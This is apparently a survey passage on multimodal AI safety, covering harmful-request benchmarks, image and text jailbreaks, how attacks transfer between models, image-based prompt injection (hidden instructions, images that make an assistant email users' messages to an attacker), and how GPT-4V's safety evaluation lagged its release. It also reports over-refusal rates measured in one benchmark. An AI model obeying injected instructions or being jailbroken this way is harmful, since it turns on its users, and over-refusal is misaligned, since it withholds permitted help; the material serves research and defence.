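Many items in OmniSafeBench-MM may still not need their images. Jia and colleagues have a language model write a harmful request, extract its keyword and generate a picture of that keyword. They describe no step that removes the keyword from the text, so the text of the basic items probably reveals the harmful content without the image. Some of the attacks then move that content into the image, so how much the text reveals should vary from one attack to another.

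In MME-Safety, Shi and colleagues labelled each item's text and image separately by whether the harmful intention was obvious, indirect or hidden. The 3,801 items are spread almost evenly over the nine combinations, so researchers can compare items where one part alone reveals the harm with items that need both parts to reveal it. Across 17 models, the share of harmful answers ranged from 11.3% for a large Qwen3-VL model to 55.6% for DeepSeek-VL2.

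When the text was harmless in itself and the image made the danger obvious, 93% of the answers were relevant to the request, compared with only 50.8% when the image was also harmless in itself. Models thus most often fail to understand the items that most require them to combine text and image, so a low rate of harmful answers on those items could easily be accidental.

*EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026) tested more directly whether models give safe answers for the right reasons. Li and Liu collected 1,181 scenarios and wrote 2,452 altered versions, most of which change the text, the writing in the image or a single object. A model should stop refusing if an edit removes the danger, and its response should stay the same if the edit changes something irrelevant. Li and Liu also asked each model, in a separate query, to identify the risk and the evidence for it.

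GPT-5.4 was the judge and received a reference description of the evidence but not the image. In a check of 200 records, it agreed with people on 92.5% of decisions about the models' ordinary answers. Across 11 VLMs, 29.8% of all records had an appropriate answer with incomplete or incorrect evidence, and only 9.8% had one with adequate evidence. The models often identified the relevant words and objects but failed to explain how these created a risk together.

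The altered versions are useful because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the danger in 77.9% of the scenarios that an edit later made safe. In 74.9% of those cases, it also gave a safe and helpful answer to the edited version, for an overall success rate of 58.4%, the highest of any model tested. Claude also gave the fewest harmful answers to unsafe requests, but Li and Liu's judge classified 29.6% of its records as over-refusal. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Vision described the evidence well when asked, but it complied with 61.1% of the unsafe requests.

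In *EviSafe*, evidence about a model's reasons still comes only from its answers. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*, argue that benchmarks should also examine its internal representations. They propose four measurements:

- whether a simple classifier can detect harm in the representations
- whether the detected signal depends on the text and image together
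- whether changing parts of the representation changes the signal
- whether such a change leaves the handling of harmless inputs intact

For the second measurement, they isolate what the combination of text and image adds:

$$r = h_o - h_v - h_t + \mu_{\text{ben}}$$

Here $h_o$ is the model's representation of the full input, $h_v$ and $h_t$ are its representations of the image alone and the text alone, and $\mu_{\text{ben}}$ is the average representation of harmless full inputs.

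In Qwen3.5-9B, a classifier reading the ordinary representation $h_o$ correctly distinguished harmless, openly toxic and implicitly toxic inputs 87.7% of the time. For the implicitly toxic inputs, whose harm was supposed to depend on the image, its average estimate of the probability of implicit toxicity was 0.81 with the image and 0.82 after Park and colleagues removed it. The classifier apparently relied on the text, as a model can on a leaking benchmark. In LlavaGuard, a VLM trained to detect unsafe content, a classifier reading $r$ did depend on the image, and its estimate fell from 0.86 to 0.02 when the image was removed.

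Park and colleagues could also suppress LlavaGuard's signal for implicit toxicity without affecting how it handled harmless inputs, but only with changes in a narrow range. They found no such range in Qwen3.5, and even in LlavaGuard the changes made the generated answers only modestly safer. The two models differ in purpose and training, so the comparison cannot show what caused the difference. These measurements also require access to a model's weights, which outside researchers lack for most commercial VLMs.

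## How do jailbreaks by image differ from jailbreaks by text?

Anyone can try to jailbreak a chatbot by typing a prompt, but making the adversarial images of 2023 usually required access to a model's weights, or at least those of its image encoder. With that access, an attacker could control the model's answers more precisely than with text. Researchers also tend to treat an adversarial image as a failure of robustness, as when a classifier labels a slightly altered photo of a panda a gibbon, and a jailbreak in plain words as a failure of safety training.

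These contrasts fit the best-known examples of each attack but do not hold in general, because an image can contain a readable request and a text prompt can be a meaningless string of characters. Whether an attack transfers to other models seems to depend at least as much on whether it is readable as on whether it uses an image.

### What an attacker gains from pixels

Bailey and colleagues compared adversarial images with adversarial text suffixes made by GCG on the same VLM, a version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat. The suffixes were 32 tokens long, the number they say an image takes up in this model. The suffix jailbroke the model in 82% of cases, and a slightly altered image did so in 92%. When the model had to output one exact sentence, the suffix succeeded in 13.5% of cases and the image in 99%. This task requires much finer control, since any compliant answer counts as a jailbreak.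 Most of the GCG outputs were near misses that contained the right sentence followed by extra tokens.

Some models do not let an attacker adjust an image gradually. Meta's Chameleon converts each image into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so a small change to the pixels either leaves a token unchanged or replaces it with another. This makes the search discrete, as it is for text. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to approximate this conversion smoothly so that they could use gradients. On 80 harmful requests, their images had an attack success rate of 71.3%, compared with 63.8% for the text attack GCG and 2.5% without an attack. They estimate that the images took a little over a third as much computation as GCG.

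But these rates apply only when the approximation replaces Chameleon's own conversion. When the original conversion was restored, the images' success rate fell to 47.5%, below GCG's, and images made with another version of the approximation stopped working altogether. The advantage of images therefore depends on how a model processes them, as well as on how many pixels they have.

Images are also harder to filter. A language model assigns GCG's suffixes very low probability, so developers can use that measure to block them, but Rando and colleagues' images scored no worse on it than ordinary pictures. A defence called Circuit Breakers, which disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful answers, worked against both kinds of attack. It cut the images' success rate to 3.8% or less, even though its training used only text. But the defended model often produced gibberish, so some of the added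 safety came from making it less useful.

### Competing goals and gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed an explanation of text jailbreaks that many later papers adopted. They point out that an adversarial example makes a model commit an error, such as classifying a panda as a gibbon, whereas a jailbreak draws out an ability that the model has and its developer wants to restrict. A jailbroken chatbot may therefore explain competently how to commit a crime.

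Wei and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training fails to prevent jailbreaks. One is that it competes with other goals, because developers also train the model to continue text plausibly and to follow instructions. If a user asks the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, the model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless, and a refusal would be very unlikely after such an opening in ordinary text. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 no longer gave the harmful answers. Another of their attacks set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal, and reversing those rules removed the effect for every request in the test set.

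The other reason, which they call mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns from a vast range of text but receives safety training on a much narrower range. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained no requests in that form. It answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English.

Wei and colleagues built attacks on these principles and tested them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming, and 317 more that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer directly. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests, including all 32 from the companies' red teaming. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models alone would not solve the problem, because the conflict lies in the training goals and new abilities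 open new gaps. They argued that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Neither reason is specific to text, and *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both to multimodal jailbreaks. FigStep fits them well. The request to complete a list sets helpfulness against safety, and the picture presents the harmful words in a form that safety training did not cover. Conversely, GCG works on text but looks more like an attack on robustness. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found that its suffixes dominate the information that reaches the last few tokens before the answer begins. Suffixes that did this more strongly worked on more requests, and suppressing the effect at least halved their success with little loss of usefulness. A better division of the attacks would be by what they rely on:

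| Medium | Relies on the model understanding a message | Relies on optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Role play, encoded requests | GCG suffixes |
| Image | FigStep | The adversarial images of 2023 |
| Usual explanation | Conflicts or gaps in safety training | Lack of robustness |

The explanations for these failures remain hypotheses. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes their causes as insufficiently understood, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) is still testing mismatched generalisation as an explanation by combining attacks that a model resists individually.

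### Images optimised on one model rarely work on another

Most attackers cannot obtain the weights of a commercial model, so they would have to optimise an image on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such images transfer between models, using more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built. Most of the others came from Prismatic, a collection of VLMs with different image encoders, language models and training data. They optimised each image to make a model give detailed harmful answers to a set of requests. Claude 3 Opus then rated how harmful and how useful the model's answers to new requests were.

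Images jailbroke every attacked VLM in fewer than 500 optimisation steps, whether or not its language model had received safety training. But an image optimised on one VLM had no effect on any other, even one with the same image encoder or language model.

Optimising an image against several models at once did not make it work on other models. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised one image for each of three groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Optimising for eight models took about as many steps as for one, so adding models apparently did little to steer the optimisation towards a weakness that all VLMs share.

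The exceptions involved nearly identical models. The team took four VLMs with the same starting components and trained three of them on additional data. An image optimised on the first raised the others' ratings from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the attacked model. Images also transferred to later versions of the same model, but the effect faded as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the rating was about 40% with the image and 30% without it. When the team optimised an image on eight of these near-identical models together, it worked almost fully on a ninth.

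Every image failed against one closely related model, which had the same starting components but whose connecting layers had gone through a separate first stage of training, as LLaVA's matrix did. This suggests that transfer depends heavily on how a VLM feeds visual information into its language model. Schaeffer and colleagues stress that they do not claim transferable images are impossible, and that they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

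Two smaller studies had found the same pattern. Bailey and colleagues optimised an image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It succeeded in 99.8% of cases on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. In *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) collected 1,445 harmful questions and tested 11 models, including a commercial one, with Llama Guard as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the VLMs. Chen and colleagues optimised both kinds of adversarial image on MiniGPT-4.

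| VLM | No attack | Image by Qi and colleagues' method | Image by Bailey and colleagues' method | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 9.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The optimised images more than tripled the rate of harmful answers on MiniGPT-4 and made little difference on the other models. FigStep, whose pictures contain readable words, raised the rate on all five open models, but on GPT-4V it produced only about one harmful answer in the whole set. Gong and colleagues reported a much higher rate for FigStep on GPT-4V, but they counted the best of five attempts. *Unveiling the Safety of GPT-4o* (2024) also suggests that OpenAI may have added defences against such pictures in the meantime.

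The optimised images got no harmful answers from GPT-4V, but this is weak evidence that it can withstand adversarial images in general. Chen and colleagues note that these attacks leave the harmful question in the text, where GPT-4V can recognise it. Text attacks hardly did better in their tests. The best GCG suffix got harmful answers from GPT-4 in 2.4% of cases, compared with 0.7% without an attack.

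### Text attacks transfer unevenly

That 2.4% is far below most of the success rates Zou and colleagues reported for GCG in 2023. A single suffix, optimised on the open Vicuna and Guanaco models, succeeded in 47.4% of cases on GPT-3.5, 29.1% on GPT-4, 37.6% on Claude 1 and 36.1% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 1.8% on Claude 2. Without the suffix, the highest rate on any of these models was 8.0%. Some of the transfer may reflect Vicuna's similarity to the GPT models, since it was trained on ChatGPT conversations. Transfer began to decline when the optimisation ran too long, a sign that the suffix was adapting to quirks of the source models.

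Others soon had difficulty reproducing such results on a wider range of models. In October 2023, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* reported that a suffix optimised on Vicuna became much less effective on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) examined this more thoroughly in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated Zou and colleagues' procedure with three sets of source models, made three suffixes for each set, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models.

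Transfer was inconsistent, and on average the suffixes had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat, Gemma and Starling. Developers had trained all three on human or AI preferences between answers, as well as examples of good answers. Even suffixes optimised on one size of LLaMA-2-Chat did not reliably work on the other. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They also used a stricter test of success than Zou and colleagues, who had searched for standard refusal phrases. Meade and colleagues instead used Llama Guard to judge whether an answer was harmful.

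In 2024, text jailbreaks had transferred to some models and image jailbreaks to almost none, but the experiments used different models and judges. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, made a fairer comparison by running GCG on 16 of the Prismatic VLMs on which images had failed to transfer. They optimised each suffix on two models and tested it on the other 14 without an image. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and was often higher when the models shared a language model. Text still transferred unreliably, but it could transfer between VLMs where adversarial images had not.

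### Why might text transfer better?

Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that image jailbreaks fail to transfer to other models because there are vastly more possible images than possible GCG suffixes. With so much freedom, the search can find an image that works on one model, or eight, without finding one that works more widely. This fits the ease with which they jailbroke eight models at once. But attacks that alter photographs to fool image classifiers have similar freedom and often do transfer, so the number of possible inputs cannot be the whole explanation.

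Gupta and colleagues propose that what matters is whether the attack changes a model's input or its internal representation of that input. They illustrate this with a simple network that turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and then takes a weighted sum, $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network can compute exactly the same function with its internal numbers rotated by a matrix $Q$:

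$$\tilde{f}(x) = (Q^{T} w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x) = f(x)$$

Any change to $x$ affects both networks equally, so an attack on the input transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the internal numbers, the output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ in the first network and by $w \cdot Q\delta$ in the second. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network has, on average, an effect on the second of only about

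$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

times the original size, and it is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size for a language model with 7 billion parameters, this is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of a VLM like LLaVA, while an image reaches the language model as vectors and so acts more like a change to its internal numbers. To test this, they optimised such vectors directly on text-only language models. The vectors seldom worked on independently developed models, but they did work across 13 versions of one model that had received different further training and still had very similar representations. They also attacked VLMs after the projection layer, where an image enters the language model, and these attacks transferred. The projection layer therefore appears to be the main obstacle to transfer, which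 would also explain why one extra stage of training stopped every image in the earlier study from working.

One weakness of the account is that VLMs take pixels as a shared input, just as classifiers do. By the logic of the simple example, two VLMs that responded alike to every image would also share their adversarial images. The theory therefore holds only if VLMs respond differently to strange images, even if they agree on ordinary ones. Another weakness is that Rando and colleagues' images did not transfer between versions of Chameleon, even though it has no separate projection layer. Gupta and colleagues think these versions may also represent images differently, but they did not test this.

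### Images that do transfer

Attacks that change what a VLM sees in an image transferred between models better than image jailbreaks from the start. In May 2023 Zhao and colleagues made VLMs misdescribe photographs by attacking a public image encoder. Bailey and colleagues pointed out that such attacks change the content of an image, while theirs tried to hide an instruction in it. By 2025 attacks on content worked against the strongest commercial systems. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, presented that year, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) group this paper with those that alter what a model recognises in a picture, which is a different aim from getting past a refusal.

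Cui and colleagues' own attack, UltraBreak, is designed to get past refusals. It optimises one image on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and uses that image for many harmful requests. To keep the image from depending on quirks of that model, UltraBreak randomly shifts, rotates and resizes it during optimisation and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards outputs close in meaning to the intended answer, whereas earlier attacks required particular words.

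The table gives average success rates, in per cent, on models other than the one used for optimisation. There were five open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku).

| Test | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, open models | 6.0 | 5.6 | 52.2 |
| FigStep's questions, open models | 40.6 | 41.5 | 71.1 |
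| MM-SafetyBench, open models | 35.1 | 28.2 | 58.5 |
| Mixed requests, commercial models | 20.0 | 11.5 | 32.3 |

The results on open models show that images can transfer widely, as Schaeffer and colleagues had said was possible. The gain on commercial models was only about 12 points. It was measured on small versions of those models, without the most harmful requests.

Part of the effect also comes from text. UltraBreak rewords each request and tells the model how to begin its answer, a trick Wei and colleagues had described. On AdvBench, this text alone succeeded 25.5% of the time on four of the open models, and adding the image raised the rate to 57.6%. On LLaVA-1.6, the text alone already reached 91.2%, so the image added almost nothing. Cui and colleagues do not report the effect of the text alone on the commercial models.

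The UltraBreak paper attributes earlier images' failure on other models to the demand for exact words. This demand makes the attacker's measure of success change erratically from one image to the next, so the search settles on solutions that suit only one model. UltraBreak uses a measure that changes more smoothly, and it also limits the image. Without those limits, its average success on other models fell from 71.8% to 52.0% on FigStep's questions and from 57.6% to 29.9% on AdvBench. On Qwen2-VL, the model used to optimize the image, success rose on FigStep's questions and fell on AdvBench.

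With these limits in place, shapes resembling letters appeared in the image. Cui and colleagues think that such shapes transfer because VLMs of many designs learn to read text and recognise patterns. If so, the image transfers partly because it becomes a little more like FigStep's. That would also fit Gupta and colleagues' theory, because different VLMs presumably respond more similarly to writing than to noise.

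### When the user is the victim

An attacker who uses a picture for prompt injection has less control than a user attempting a jailbreak. The attacker has to get someone else to show the picture to the model, and usually does not know what that person will ask.

In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described how instructions hidden in web pages or emails could take control of a language model that reads them. In July, Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues extended the idea to pictures and audio in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023). They noted that even a chatbot without internet access is exposed, because its user may upload a picture from an email or a website.

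Bagdasaryan and colleagues optimised pictures and recordings to attack two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Some made the model output a chosen text, such as a message directing the user to a malicious site. Others made the model's first reply say that it would follow the attacker's instruction, for example to talk like a pirate. Because a chatbot processes the earlier conversation before each new reply, the model then followed the instruction in later replies. It could still answer questions about the picture, but the user could see the instruction in the first reply. The researchers present these attacks as proofs of concept and give no success rates. They also tried writing the instruction on the picture, which did not work on either model.

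In September, *Image Hijacks* measured how often image attacks succeed. Bailey and colleagues imagined a personal assistant that reads untrusted material, has access to private data and can act for its user. They optimised images for four attacks and tested them with questions not used in the optimisation. The table gives success rates in per cent, first for images in which each pixel changed by at most 8/255, then for the best result under any limit.

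| What the image should make the model do | At most 8/255 | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Output an exact sentence that sends the user to a malicious website | 99 | 100 |
| Copy the user's message into a command that emails it to the attacker | 73 | 100 |
| Comply with harmful requests | 92 | 92 |
| Answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome | 5 | 85 |

The last attack needed a different method, because it is hard to write out every answer that a false belief would affect. Bailey and colleagues gave the model a written instruction to treat the claim as fact, then optimised the image until it produced nearly the same next-word probabilities without the instruction. With the best image, the model repeated the claim and also answered a related question as if it were true, naming the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower. However, subtle versions of the image mostly failed, and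 the test had only 20 questions.

Bailey and colleagues also considered an assistant that looks at screenshots, where an attacker might control only one picture on a web page. An altered square covering 7% of the image produced the exact sentence in 95% of cases if its position was fixed. If the position varied, the square had to cover about half the image. All four attacks needed the model's weights, and the images did not work on the other models the team tested.

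### From hidden writing to agents that read screens

An attacker who writes an instruction in an image needs neither access to the model's weights nor optimisation, provided the model can read the text. Security researcher Johann Rehberger described prompt injection through an image in Google's Bard in a 2023 blog post, which *Unbridled Icarus* (2024) cites. In October 2023 Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, posted an apparently blank picture with off-white text on a white background. The text was an instruction not to describe the text and to mention a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora instead. When Goodside asked GPT-4V about the picture, it advertised the sale.

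Three months earlier, attacks that put text in images had failed on LLaVA and PandaGPT, probably because those models read text poorly. GPT-4V was more vulnerable to this attack because it was more capable, much as GPT-4 could be attacked with Base64-encoded requests because it could understand Base64.

An attack through an image can do more harm when the model can act. Some agents operate a browser or computer by looking at screenshots, so they could mistake any text on the screen for an instruction, including text in an advertisement, email or pop-up window. Tests of such agents in 2025 and 2026 have generally found that safeguards make injected instructions much less likely to succeed but don't stop them all, and that attackers who keep trying succeed more often than those who try once. Anthropic, for example, reported in 2025 that new safeguards had roughly halved the success rate of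 attacks on its browser agent.

Prompt injection poses nearly the same problem in text and in images. An agent can receive the same injected instruction as characters in a page's code or as pixels in a screenshot. In both cases it reads the instruction correctly but mistakes it for a request from its user. Better image recognition would not correct this mistake, and neither would more training to refuse harmful requests, because the instruction may be as innocuous as "send this email". Teaching models whose instructions to follow could in principle work for both text and images.

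Researchers still treat jailbreaks and injections as separate problems, though they increasingly cover them together. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) classify 65 studies by the attacker's goal. They count 21 on getting past safety training and 14 on taking control of a model's behaviour. Images or video feature in 58 of the 65.

*Walking the Embedding Space* (2026) describes an attack that uses an image to deliver instructions to a VLM connected to a collection of documents. It notes that the defences used in practice against prompt injection, such as classifiers that look for instructions and filters for improbable text, inspect only the written input, so they do not examine instructions delivered in an image.

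## How far did safety evaluation lag behind the release of image input?

The length of the lag depends on which release and which kind of evaluation are compared. OpenAI published its safety report, the *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), on 25 September 2023, the same day it began to give ChatGPT's paying users image input. By then, Microsoft had been offering GPT-4's image input to Bing users for 69 days. Outside researchers took another six weeks to publish a benchmark of harmful requests made through pictures.

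### GPT-4V from training to release

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and showed it to the public in a livestream on 14 March 2023. *GPT-4 Release*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, photographed a drawing of a website during the livestream, and GPT-4 wrote code for a working version.

Early access began the same month with Be My Eyes, a company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers. Until early August, nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested a tool built on GPT-4V. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. They found that the model made basic errors with great confidence, such as listing an item that was not on a menu. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on the tool for reading prescriptions, checking for allergens or crossing the street. More than a thousand other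 early users tried GPT-4V over three months, and OpenAI studied samples of their requests from July and August.

Faces were one reason for the delay in releasing image input more widely. The New York Times reported this in July 2023, in an article that also appeared as the Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*. Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, had used the tool to tell shampoo from conditioner in a hotel bathroom, but the app later stopped describing people's faces to him. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, told the newspaper that the model could identify mainly public figures and might invent a name for someone who was almost famous. OpenAI also worried that it would comment on people's gender or emotional state. There was a legal risk too, because Illinois and European countries require consent for the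 use of biometric data. Agarwal said OpenAI was working out how to handle these and other safety concerns before a wide release. A week before that release, Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) was still explaining to frustrated users why the tool might blur faces or leave them out.

Microsoft, an OpenAI investor with access to the same technology, moved faster. Some Bing users had image input in June. On 18 July, *Furthering our AI ambitions* (Mehdi and Spataro, 2023) announced that Microsoft was rolling it out broadly and named GPT-4 as the model behind it. The announcement contains general assurances about privacy and responsible AI but no results from tests with images. Microsoft had at least one safeguard, since Bing told users that a "privacy blur" hid faces from the chatbot, but a spokesperson declined to give the Times technical details.

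| Date in 2023 | Who could use GPT-4's image input | Days before the system card |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Nobody outside early access, which began that month | 195 |
| June | Some Bing users | About 100 |
| 18 July | Bing users, in a broad rollout | 69 |
| 25 September | ChatGPT Plus and Enterprise users, over two weeks | 0 |

### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI measured how often GPT-4V refused risky requests and how often it picked the right answer from five options. The accuracy tests covered abilities that could cause harm, such as solving CAPTCHAs or naming the city in a photograph.

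Many of the refusal tests concerned people in pictures. OpenAI asked the model to identify celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, who served as examples of private individuals. It also tested for what it called ungrounded inferences, conclusions that neither the image nor the text supports, such as a woman's job guessed from her photograph. Early versions answered such questions with stereotypes, so OpenAI trained the released version to refuse them all. It described this as a conservative approach that it hoped to relax later.

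Two further tests adapted existing text tests to images. OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots to see whether the model would obey them in that form even if it resisted them as text. It also took the tests it had used for GPT-4 on subjects such as self-harm and violence, and replaced up to two words in each with pictures, which it called image synonyms. For example, a picture of a knife might replace the word "kill".

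OpenAI also used image synonyms in training. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each text request, OpenAI replaced each phrase with an image from the web, and people removed the poor examples.

| Test | Refused |
|---|---|
| Identifying people | More than 98% |
| Illicit advice | 97.2% |
| Ungrounded inferences | 100% |
| Screenshots of a set of text requests | 100%, with a separate refusal system |

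OpenAI wanted refusals to be brief, and the model was less good at this. The share of refusals in the right style rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences.

These rates are high, but OpenAI made both its harmful training examples and some of its tests by replacing words with pictures, so the 97.2% may partly measure how well the model learned that format. OpenAI does not say how many requests the percentages are based on. It cites Qi and colleagues for the idea of putting part of a jailbreak into an image, but it reports no test of images with optimised pixels, which were the subject of their paper.

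OpenAI had prepared for pictures of text. A tool read any writing in an uploaded image and passed it to the filter that already checked written requests. Six weeks later, FigStep still had some success against GPT-4V. Gong and colleagues allowed five attempts per question, so their results do not directly contradict OpenAI's 100% figure, but they do suggest that the figure depended on familiar kinds of screenshots.

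OpenAI's outside red teamers found problems that the percentages did not show. GPT-4V usually refused to write about a well-known hate group when the user named it, but it sometimes wrote songs or poems praising a hate figure or group when given only a picture. It knew the historical meaning of the Templar cross but not its use by modern hate groups. It read medical scans inconsistently and could confuse left and right. When red teamers showed it several state flags and asked where to move, it favoured whichever flag came first. OpenAI expected people to find many more weaknesses like this last one once the model was in general use.

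### The weapons assessment that carried over

OpenAI did not make weapons risks a focus of its image tests. In a footnote, it explains that GPT-4V inherits the GPT-4 assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, self-replication, and the model's interaction with other systems, because image input "does not meaningfully alter the capabilities for these categories".

This is defensible. If the language model already has the dangerous knowledge, a user can ask for it in writing, and a picture adds little. The red teamers also found signs that GPT-4V's vision was too poor to help much. It misidentified drawings of the chemical structures of fentanyl and cocaine, and its instructions for making dangerous compounds could contain errors.

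But images could help with tasks that are hard to put into words, such as working out from a photograph why an experiment failed. Testing this would require giving people the same task with and without image input, and OpenAI reports no such comparison. The red teamers also found that GPT-4V could extract complex information from specialised scientific figures, but unreliably. The argument for reusing the old assessment therefore depended on the model staying bad at this, and would need rechecking for each more capable successor.

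### From release to attack, benchmark and training data

A lag is the time from a release to some later event:

$$L = t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{release}}$$

The lag is negative if the event came before the release of image input. It is worth measuring for at least three kinds of event. A published attack shows that someone outside the developer has looked for weaknesses. A benchmark lets people compare models. Public training data or a guard model (a separate model that screens requests or answers) gives developers a way to fix the weaknesses they find.

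For LLaVA, released on 17 April 2023, the first interval depends on which attack is counted and how it is dated. On 26 May, 39 days after the release, Zhao and colleagues published an attack that made VLMs misdescribe pictures. The first attack on refusals, by Qi and colleagues, came on 22 June, after 66 days. That paper did not include results on LLaVA itself until an August revision, so Carlini and colleagues, who published a few days after the June version, got past LLaVA's safety training before Qi and colleagues did. The Stack's *OpenAI faces novel jailbreak risks with GPT-4v image service* instead dates the work of Qi and colleagues to 16 August, which would make the interval 121 days.

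Google's chatbot Bard was the first widely available commercial service to accept image input, according to DeepLearning.AI's newsletter item *ChatGPT accepts voice, image input, output*. Google added the feature on 13 July 2023, a few days before Microsoft added image input to Bing Chat. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Now Supports Visual Search* (2023) described the two features as similar, if not the same.

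The next table shows the number of days from each release to three milestones in public research on images: the first attack on refusals (22 June 2023), the first benchmark of harmful requests in pictures (9 November 2023, when Gong and colleagues released FigStep and its questions), and VLGuard, the safety-training data of Zong and colleagues (3 February 2024). For Gemini, the count starts on 13 December 2023, when Google opened image input to developers, a week after announcing the model. The last row, on speech, uses separate dates.

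| System | Release | Attack | Benchmark | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 17 April 2023 | 66 | 206 | 292 |
| Bard | 13 July 2023 | −21 | 119 | 205 |
| GPT-4V in Bing | 18 July 2023 | −26 | 114 | 200 |
| GPT-4V in ChatGPT | 25 September 2023 | −95 | 45 | 131 |
| Gemini 1.0 | 13 December 2023 | −174 | −34 | 52 |
| Claude 3 | 4 March 2024 | −256 | −116 | −30 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 25 September 2024 | −461 | −321 | −235 |
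| GPT-4o voice | 30 July 2024 | −62 | About 90 | No firm date |

These intervals are upper limits, because an earlier attack or dataset may have escaped notice. They also depend on the event chosen as the endpoint. VLSafe, a November 2023 collection of harmful requests paired with pictures, also included training examples, and ending LLaVA's last interval there would cut it from 292 days to about seven months. But Hu and colleagues later found that the harm in VLSafe is nearly always in the text. Counting only guard models would lengthen the interval to almost 14 months, since LlavaGuard appeared in June 2024.

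The table shows a single delay at the start more than a lag that recurred with every model. Researchers produced a benchmark about seven months after LLaVA's release and VLGuard almost ten months after it. Developers who released image input later could use both from the first day. On the day Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision, it also released a version of Llama Guard that accepts images.

A negative number means that a benchmark existed before the model's release, not that anyone had tested the model. The November 2023 benchmark existed when Google opened Gemini to developers, but the tests of Gemini Pro Vision with the HADES attack came in March 2024, three months after the release. Prompt injection attacks appeared sooner because they needed no special tools. Johann Rehberger described an image-based attack on Bard within days of the release of image input, and Riley Goodside got GPT-4V to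 follow a nearly invisible instruction in October 2023, within weeks of the model's arrival in ChatGPT.

For GPT-4V alone, the answer varies widely with the starting date and with what counts as a warning. The first benchmark came 45 days after the model arrived in ChatGPT, 114 days after it arrived in Bing, and 240 days after the March demonstration. If an attack on another VLM was warning enough, OpenAI had that warning 95 days before the ChatGPT release.

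### The same intervals for ChatGPT

The estimated lag varies even more for text, because researchers had been studying harmful language from models for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table gives an early and a late end date for each interval.

| Event | Early end date | Days | Late end date | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Jailbreaks written by users, December 2022 | A few | GCG, 27 July 2023 | 239 |
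| Benchmark | RealToxicityPrompts, September 2020 | About −800 | AdvBench, 27 July 2023 | 239 |
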